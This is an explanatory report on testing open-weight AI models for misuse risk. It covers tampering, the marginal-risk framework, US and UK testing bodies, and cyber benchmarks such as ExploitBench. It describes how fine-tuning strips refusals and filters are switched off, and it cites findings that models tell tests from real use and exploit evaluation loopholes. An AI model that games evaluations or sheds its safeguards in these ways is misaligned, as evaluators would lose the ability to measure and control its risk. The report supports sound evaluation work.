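# Testing open-weight AI models for risk: what evaluators and standards bodies need to establish

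## Why open-weight models need different tests

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and change. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without asking its developer. A closed-weight model stays on machines that its developer controls. Users reach it through a website or an API, which lets their own software send requests to those machines and receive answers.

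News reports often call open-weight models "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) avoids that label for most of them because developers usually withhold the training data and the code that produced the weights. Withholding them makes little difference to risk, because someone who has the weights can misuse the model without the training data or code.

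Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it handles medical shorthand, but the same procedure with other data can train a model to answer requests it used to refuse.

Developers of closed-weight models rely on two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, for example by training the model to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. System-level safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters that scan requests and answers, or account checks. When a developer publishes a model's weights, they contain only the model-level safeguards. The developer can publish a filter alongside them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out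 that anyone who runs the model can easily switch the filter off.

### Three facts that change testing

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people have copies on their own computers, so the developer cannot undo the release, monitor or cut off anyone's use, or stop anyone from modifying the model.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If gpt-oss-120b had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but every existing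 copy would have kept working as before.

Testing before release is the last check that can still change the developer's decision about an open-weight model, whereas for a closed-weight model it is one of several checks. These tests are becoming less dependable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. After release, users also find better ways to draw ability out of the same weights. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning lifted a model well above its advertised performance.

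Computer crime is the clearest example of how providers lose sight of misuse when a model's weights are open. If an attacker uses ChatGPT, OpenAI will probably notice and ban the account, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that an attacker who runs an open-weight model locally can operate "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". An evaluator of such a model therefore cannot count account bans or filters as protection. The evaluator also has no usage records to show whether a predicted misuse is happening, because nobody holds them. Tse and colleagues suggest substitutes, including abuse patterns on comparable closed-weight services and checks on modified versions that people post publicly, but concede that these do not fully replace the missing records.

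Open-weight models need different tests mainly because users can modify them. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful capability. Fine-tuning is the usual method, but a user can also prune parts of the network, merge two models or edit specific weights. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites studies that reversed protective training with fewer than 100 examples. Even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect.

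Testers have to assume that a modified version of an open-weight frontier model, meaning one near the limit of current capability, will exist and circulate, even if very few people could produce it. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise just to run, and Tse and colleagues expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. They sort users into four groups: ordinary users who leave the weights alone, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. But one capable team can strip the safeguards and repost the result for ordinary users to download.

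Closed-weight models also have weaknesses. Users get around their refusals with prompts called jailbreaks, and researchers have overridden their safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. The developer of a closed-weight model can respond by patching the model or shutting down the service, an option that developers give up when they release a model's weights.

### Why the shipped model is the wrong thing to test alone

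Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 100 requests for help with malware, and it refuses 95. If the model is closed-weight, this is a fair or even pessimistic estimate of how often customers would be refused, because the developer's filters would also block some of the other five requests. If the model is open-weight, the result applies only to people who use it unmodified. Others can download a version with the refusals removed, which the evaluator hasn't tested.

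Refusals also distort measurements of ability. A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge to answer it, but the two are not equally safe to release. A little fine-tuning may be enough to make the first model answer, while the second would still need the missing knowledge, either from new training data or from documents the user supplies. Testing through the developer's API can add to the error, because the API may include filters that the downloaded model lacks.

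Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through fine-tuning. They also say an open-weight model should be treated as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of as-released capability than a closed-weight one. The advice is notable because it would constrain Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM series of open-weight models, which employs three of the eight contributors. Casper and his 21 co-authors, who come from universities, Hugging Face, the UK government's testing body and elsewhere, also say that evaluators must test how models behave after tampering to assess real-world risk. Practice is well behind this advice, as they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

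Judging whether a release is acceptable takes more than a worst-case test. It also depends on marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds beyond what a baseline already makes possible. The evaluator may choose no AI, existing open-weight models, or closed-weight models as the baseline. A model that matches tools already free to download may add very little risk, even if its answers look alarming. The risk must also be weighed against the release's benefits, such as use on private data that must stay on site and adaptation to languages that large developers neglect.

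### The main kinds of evaluation

A risk evaluation is a structured attempt to find out whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. Evaluators use five main types.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it cheap to repeat and easy to compare across models. Its scores come out too high if the questions or answers were in the model's training data, a fault known as contamination.
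- A cyber range is a simulated computer network. Evaluators use it to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack, from first entry to final goal, where a benchmark might test only single steps.
- In red-teaming, testers play the attacker and search for ways to make the model behave harmfully. It suits problems that nobody has thought to write a test question for.
- An uplift study compares how well people do a task with the model and without it. It comes closest to the question policymakers care about, and it needs human participants.
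- In a tampering test, evaluators modify the model as an attacker might and then measure it again. The best-known form is malicious fine-tuning, in which they train the model towards harm to estimate the worst it could do.

Evaluators can combine these types of test, for example by giving the same benchmark to the shipped model and to a tampered copy. The difference between the two scores shows how much ability the safeguards suppressed. Every type of test depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. For an open-weight model, that error has permanent effects because users can keep trying to bring out the missed ability for as long as they like.

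### Who does the testing

Developers test first, since only they have the model before release. Open weights make outside testing easier after release, because outsiders can examine the model's internals, attack it with the same tools a criminal would use, and repeat one another's experiments without the developer's permission. Academic groups do much of the research on tampering. Private companies test as well. Axios reported that Graphistry and Semgrep each ran security evaluations of GLM-5.2 within days of its release by Z.ai in June 2026.

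The two government bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. UK AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. The American centre has also changed names, and the two have run joint tests under several of its names.

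The centre has had three names. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a turn away from regulation and towards innovation. Since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

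The latest name almost certainly comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents across the executive branch, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The timing fits, as NIST last edited its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the signing, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. Other agencies made similar changes. NASA, for example, revised Friesen's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), which now cites the order by number. The link is still an inference, because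 NIST's page on the centre gives no reason for the new name. The order also does not fully explain the name, since simply swapping the terms would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

The new name does not narrow the centre's work to superhuman machines. The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella notes. The remit has hardly moved either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks as the 2025 statement, with "SI" for "AI" and a few references to a particular NIST laboratory removed:

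- develop guidelines for measuring and improving security, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of US and "adversary" systems, and how widely people adopt foreign ones;
- look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
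- coordinate testing with other federal bodies, including the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies;
- represent US interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome, and in international standards work.

Nothing in this list gives the centre power to compel a developer to hand over a model. It doesn't need that power for models with published weights, including Chinese ones, because its staff can download them.

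Its standing inside the government is less settled than its remit. In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of getting it, and a successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. Staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could let politics affect the findings and others think could bring the centre more influence and money. The same story described a halt in the centre's published research, which Congress began asking about in August. The halt was either partial or temporary, because NIST lists the centre's draft guidance on uplift studies as open for comment until 22 February 2027.

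### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of research at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights later. GLM-5.2 had come out only two months earlier, on 16 June. Axios described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in agentic work, meaning multi-step tasks done with tools, at roughly half the running cost. Graphistry called GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for cybersecurity work close to the frontier. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai may have trained the model on the outputs of those two American models without permission. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

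DeepSeek, another Chinese company, makes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026. That model and the two GLM releases stand out among the open-weight systems in NIST's list of CAISI's work this year. The list doesn't rank models, and it favours Chinese ones because CAISI's remit singles out adversaries' systems, but the private security tests of GLM-5.2 also suggest that Chinese open-weight models stand out. Among American open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is still widely used, though it dates from 2025.

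The best closed-weight models are still some months ahead of open-weight ones. In June, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, predicted that an open model would rival Anthropic's Fable, one of the strongest closed-weight models, before the end of the year.

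## Choosing the threats and the baseline

Before running any test, an evaluator has to decide who might misuse the model, what harm they might do and through which steps, and estimate how much of that harm they could do without it. Otherwise nobody can interpret the results. For example, a model's explanation of how a toxin damages nerves may repeat a textbook or supply the one piece of information an attacker lacked.

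*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how exact a threat statement can be. Each of its scenarios names an actor, a target and a route of attack. In one, a fairly capable criminal group breaks into a small company through an application exposed to the internet, then demands money both to unlock the company's data and to keep it private. The researchers first estimate the risk without significant use of AI so they can later work out how much AI adds. Splitting the attack into steps also shows how little of it a single test may cover. For example, a test of exploit-writing is relevant to the break-in but not to choosing victims or collecting a ransom.

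Evaluators also have to decide which threats to leave out. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents, including flaws that spread from one popular open-weight model to every product built on it. They leave out loss of control, in which AI systems escape human oversight, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out the framework that much of the later debate relies on. The 25 authors came mostly from universities, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and other organisations that publish or host open-weight models. They apply marginal risk to intentional misuse, with closed-weight models or older technologies such as web search as the baseline. Their method, adapted from computer security, has six steps:

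1. Identify the threat, including the attackers, their resources and how they would carry out the misuse.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties).
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, perhaps using the same models.
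6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open-weight models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

The framework can produce findings for or against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a fine-tuned image model lets people with no editing skill make them of a specific person, and many of these models run on a phone or laptop.

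### The six steps applied to a novice attacker

Suppose an attacker can run other people's hacking tools but cannot write an exploit, which is code that turns a software flaw into control of a machine. The attacker gets a strong open-weight model with its refusals removed and rents hardware to run it. They then pick a browser flaw that the vendor has just disclosed and patched, have the model write an exploit, and lure people with unpatched browsers to a website that carries it. This threat is much narrower than "cyberattacks". Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump together threats that need separate analysis, such as finding flaws and writing malware.

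The existing risk is substantial. Metasploit, a free security-testing toolkit, already gives beginners ready-made exploits, but they still lack working exploits for new flaws. Sophisticated attackers have long used automated tools to find flaws. Existing defences are layered: browsers update themselves, other protections limit what a compromised browser can reach, and companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

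Evidence of marginal risk was thin in early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open-weight model. Evaluators now have measurements, including some from July 2026, when the British and American testing bodies examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets towards a working exploit for known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32%. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits. It did not reach the final stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

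A half-finished exploit is nearly useless to a novice, who cannot complete it, but it could save a skilled attacker a lot of work. The same 32% may therefore mean little added risk from novices but much more from skilled attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues expect defenders to benefit from the same models, because they have better access to their own systems and can search them for flaws on a large scale. That argument is weaker for this threat, since the vendor has already found and patched the flaw. The outcome depends on whether users install the patch before the novice has a working exploit. A model that writes exploits quickly gives users less time, and its ability to find flaws doesn't help a hospital install updates faster.

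On this evidence, Kimi K3 adds little for novices, but confidence in that judgement should be low. ExploitBench covers a single piece of software, and no novices took part. The testers also assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its weights, so the result does not cover fine-tuned copies. If a later model finished even a few of the exploits, the evaluator would have to revisit the evidence of marginal risk.

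### What NTIA concluded in 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) conducted the study and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restrictions or to show that they would never be appropriate.

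NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed weights, greater with large general-purpose models than with other technology such as search engines, and greater with future releases than with models already available. Few risks could clearly meet all three conditions on the evidence available at the time. One weakness of this approach, which NTIA acknowledged, is that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence for restricting a capability might appear only after someone had released a model with that capability.

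NTIA proposed a monitoring cycle in which the government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act when a risk crossed its threshold. The government would also monitor closed-weight models, because open-weight models would probably match them within months or years. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure its length, since restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model.

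An appendix illustrates the method with a table for a weapon that an individual might build with a model's help. The table's two axes are how much training the person would need and how hard the materials are to obtain. If someone with a relevant master's degree could build the weapon from materials sold without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average adult could build it even with heavily regulated materials, the only option listed is to restrict the models. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

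### What has changed since

In 2024, NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Models have since become far more capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed-weight model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores mean that nobody can assume NTIA's finding still holds, though they do not show that a novice could build a weapon.

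The change is clearer in computer security. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the same attack. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders.

The leading developers of open-weight models have changed too. In 2024 NTIA worried that rival countries would build on American open-weight models, many of which it considered more advanced than most closed-weight models made elsewhere. The House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were in wide use across the American economy and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the same price and performance. An American rule on publishing weights would not bind the companies that now make the strongest open-weight models. Export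 controls might still reach them, and Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can work at the right chokepoints.

The US government has also begun to set up voluntary pre-release testing, but Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August that it would exclude open-weight models, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the scheme covers closed-weight American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber capabilities, and that open-weight models might face review later if they make a breakthrough. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what would count as a breakthrough, whereas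 NTIA's plan depended on setting thresholds in advance.

### Counting the benefits

NTIA listed three main public-safety benefits of open weights: better cyber defence, more safety research and independent auditing. A company can adapt an open-weight model to detect intrusions, and auditors can check a developer's claims about safety. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers of closed-weight models regularly retire old ones, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. They also point out that some research, such as tracing a bias to its source, requires the training data as well as the weights.

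NTIA applied the same three comparisons to benefits as to risks. If researchers can already do a study with last month's open-weight model, only what this month's release adds counts as a benefit. Comparing all the benefits of openness with only the marginal risk of one release would favour publication, while comparing the total risk with only the marginal benefit would favour withholding the model.

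Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework has no mechanism for weighing benefits against risks and does not account for the downsides of withholding a model. An evaluator can describe benefits and risks against the same baseline, but someone with the authority to decide has to judge how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Evaluators often say "marginal risk" without specifying the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

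ExploitBench scores show how much the choice of baseline matters. GLM-5.2, which CAISI (2026) considered probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, scored 24%. Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, and GLM-5.3 had a reported score of 54% in August. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench Leaderboard* lists the closed-weight Claude Fable 5 at 78%. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the two later open-weight models and each baseline.

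| Baseline | Kimi K3 (32%) | GLM-5.3 (54%) |
|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI, assumed to score 0% | +32 | +54 |
| GLM-5.2, fixed in June (24%) | +8 | +30 |
| Best earlier open-weight model | +8 | +22 |
| Claude Fable 5, closed-weight (78%) | −46 | −24 |

These figures are rough. Government testers measured GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, while GLM-5.3's score came from its developer, Z.ai, so differences in method may explain part of the gap. Even so, an evaluator could use the same test results to describe GLM-5.3 as a large increase in risk or as no increase at all, depending on the baseline.

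The comparison with closed-weight models is the easiest to misread. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of American closed-weight models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on, so a novice cannot get the performance behind the 78% just by signing up for Fable 5. A fair comparison uses what an attacker can get from the closed model despite its safeguards, which may be much less. Kapoor and colleagues warn against the opposite mistake of assuming that those safeguards always work.

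Existing open-weight models are a more realistic baseline for what an attacker can use freely, but how much a new release adds still depends on the attacker. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains come from further training. An attacker with resources like Z.ai's might therefore have reached a similar level by training the GLM-5.2 weights released in June. GLM-5.3, released in August, adds much more for a novice, who could not have done that training.

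Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared a maliciously fine-tuned version of the model with two baselines, its own closed-weight o3 and existing open-weight models. According to Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the fine-tuned model did not outperform o3 or substantially advance what open-weight models could already do. Using both baselines is better than choosing only the more convenient one, but both rise as models improve. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this kind of release decision for relying on "a moving target" and on internal rules that nobody outside the company oversees.

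### How small steps add up

Suppose a regulator allows any open-weight release that scores no more than 25 points above the best open-weight model already available. Kimi K3 passes, at 8 points above GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 passes, at 22 points above Kimi K3. The best score has risen from 24% to 54% in two months, and both releases met the rule. If the regulator had instead fixed the baseline at GLM-5.2's 24%, the limit would have been 49% and GLM-5.3 would have failed.

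If a rule allows a rise of *d* points per release and resets the baseline each time, *n* releases can raise the score by *n* × *d* points, until it reaches the top of the scale. A developer could split one large advance into two releases so that both pass.

Equal increases in a model's score do not necessarily mean equal increases in risk. For a novice, the important change comes when a model can finish an exploit without help, and this could happen during a score increase that looks as modest as earlier ones.

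The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and says companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says developers should not base open-weight releases on comparisons with their own previous releases.

Competition between developers makes the problem worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that safety standards could erode gradually, or suddenly if one company relaxes its safeguards and many others follow. Including competitors' expected releases in the baseline would be riskier still. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

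### Marginal risk or fixed limits

Industry and open-source groups argued for assessing marginal risk in 2024, when NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance on misuse, NIST AI 800-1. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI, argued that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk a model adds. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, objected that the draft mentioned weighing the benefits of open weights only in a footnote, although NTIA, which is in the same department as NIST, had made that comparison central to its report. The practical argument for marginal risk is strong, because blocking a model that gives attackers nothing new deprives other people of its benefits without making anyone safer.

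That reasoning supports treating similar risks alike, but it does not show that the risk is acceptable. NTIA likewise wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that with only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be between a tenth and a third of the total, and even a tenth is serious if the total is catastrophic.

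Supporters of fixed limits want developers to decide in advance which capabilities are too dangerous to release. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues propose capability thresholds, which a model may cross only if its developer has adequate safeguards, and red lines, which it may not cross even with safeguards. They argue that evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably than the probability and severity of harm. For open-weight models, a threshold is almost a red line, because users can remove most of the safeguards that would justify a release.

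The industry's main reply, given in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), is that fixed standards are clear and consistent but could hold back a careful developer while competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. They also lose much of their value once somebody has published a model above the limit. Blocking an equally capable model would then withhold its benefits without making the capability any less available, although the limit could still prevent a further increase in capability.

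Some proposals for fixed limits also include a baseline that moves as models improve. Schuett and colleagues, for example, advise developers not to publish the weights of a model that is more capable than all existing models. If "existing" includes closed-weight models, that rule alone would never prevent the release of open-weight models that stay slightly behind the most capable closed-weight ones, however dangerous both became.

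It is better to use both a fixed limit on total risk and, below that limit, a marginal comparison to show what blocking a particular release would achieve. Evaluators should also report results in absolute terms where possible. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* explains, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### What a standard must fix

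A standard from NIST or another body would first have to name the threats. For each one, it should specify the attacker's skill and resources, the target, and the steps of the attack, and state which steps each test measures. "Cyber risk" is too broad, because evidence that a model poses little risk in a novice's hands may not apply to a professional group.

It would also need a dated baseline that other evaluators can reproduce. One option is GLM-5.2 as published in June 2026, with a specified set of tools, computing budget and amount of fine-tuning. Anyone who keeps a copy of the open weights can run the same model years later, whereas a closed-weight model may change or disappear. Evaluators should also report a no-AI baseline, so that readers can see how much risk grew before June 2026.

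Finally, the standard needs a rule for who may change the baseline, how often and on what evidence. Better defences would be a good reason to change it, since the *International AI Safety Report* notes that they can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. A competitor's release of a stronger model should not be enough. After any change, evaluators should keep publishing the comparison with the original baseline. Readers would then see that GLM-5.3 is both 22 points above the previous best open-weight model and 30 points above the June level.

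## Measuring what the released model can do

A model's score on a capability test depends partly on choices testers make before testing, such as how they store the weights and how long they let the model work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes most of these choices for one model. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model.

### From download to first score

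CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers it controlled, rather than through Z.ai's API or another company's. It warns that tests through those services could give different results, especially on safeguards. Self-hosting also keeps unpublished test questions out of the developer's logs, which could be used to train its next model.

The testers then had to choose a numerical precision, which is how much memory each weight takes up. The full version of GLM-5.2 uses 16 bits per weight (FP16). An 8-bit version (FP8) rounds the weights more coarsely, which can make a model slightly worse. It needs half the memory, or about 500 gigabytes instead of 1,000 for a model with 500 billion weights. CAISI ran the FP8 version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. This is a sensible way to measure what most users get, but the FP16 version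 would be safer for a worst-case estimate, since an attacker with enough hardware can run it.

For most other settings, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations. These settings control how much text the model can take into account at once, how randomly it chooses words, and how long it reasons before answering, which CAISI set to the maximum. Such details can noticeably change a score. On the mathematics benchmarks, for example, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without that prompt, the same model scored 5–10% lower.

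CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to catch errors in the set-up. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that experts can answer and most other people cannot, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students. If a wrong setting or the coarser rounding had badly damaged the model, CAISI's scores would have been lower than Z.ai's.

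This check could miss faults that appear only when the model works with software tools for hours, because both benchmarks consist of self-contained questions. Z.ai had published no cybersecurity scores for CAISI to reproduce.

### Running the tasks

Many cybersecurity tasks take dozens of steps, so CAISI ran the model as an agent. A program passed the model's commands to a computer, returned the output, and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of budget. CAISI used a general-purpose agent from Inspect, a testing toolkit that UK AISI maintains. Using the same agent for every model makes the scores comparable, though an attacker could build one that suits GLM-5.2 better.

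CAISI sets most budgets in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. On two of the benchmarks, the limit was one million "weighted" tokens. Each token the model writes counts as one weighted token. Each token it reads, including repeats, counts as 0.02, and each distinct token it reads adds another 0.23. A run that writes 600,000 tokens and reads 8.5 million, of which 1 million are distinct, would use exactly the full budget (600,000 + 170,000 + 230,000).

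An attacker can use more compute than the testers did, so it helps to know whether more would change the result. UK AISI checked this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by raising the limit on its own cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The open-weight models still matched the same closed-weight models.

CAISI ran the closed-weight models through cloud APIs, with their system-level safeguards off in the capability tests, as in the later test of Kimi K3. Every model kept its model-level safeguards, so refusals learned in training could still have lowered some scores.

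### ExploitBench

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each vulnerability, the model receives a copy of V8 that still has the flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. Because the patch points to the flaw, the benchmark tests how well the model writes exploits but barely tests how well it finds flaws. In CAISI's version, the model has 300 messages to build the most powerful exploit it can.

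Sixteen flags mark how far the model gets. It earns the first flags by making the flawed code run and then crash. Later flags require it to read and write memory that should be out of reach, and then to control which instructions the program runs next. The final and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 did not reach on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The score is the percentage of available flags the model captures across all 41.

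This scoring gives credit for incomplete exploits. A model that captures a quarter of the flags on every vulnerability scores 25%. So does a model that captures all the flags on about ten vulnerabilities and none on the rest, but only the second has produced working attacks. Evaluators should therefore report the number of complete exploits next to the score.

ExploitBench also covers only one piece of software, V8. *Open-weight models*, a page listing Epoch AI's research, includes evidence from a second browser. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working one-click exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Open-weight models can therefore write exploits for software other than V8, and evaluators cannot assume that Kimi K3's successors will pose the low marginal risk it seemed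 to pose in July.

### The Last Ones

Writing one exploit is a small part of breaking into a company. UK AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out the rest. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, and a model can use up to 100 million tokens per run. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts.

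When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reached step 17 of the range on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. One of Kimi K3's ten runs completed the range, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. Four closed-weight models already available to the public had also completed it, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

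An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one complete attack (1 − 0.9¹⁰). UK AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46 at advertised prices, so repeating the attack is cheap. But ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Repeating the attack would also be harder on a real network, where the first failed attempt might alert the security team. The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers put in a route for the attacker to find.

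The testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, and the hosting arrangements allowed them to run only some tests. They could not repeat CAISI's procedure for GLM-5.2, in which the testers controlled the servers and the precision at which the model ran.

In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new, harder ranges with stronger security measures. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, performed about as well as Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. Neither completed the hardest range. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not have to jailbreak or modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

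### What GLM-5.2 scored

The table gives some of the percentage scores from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners.

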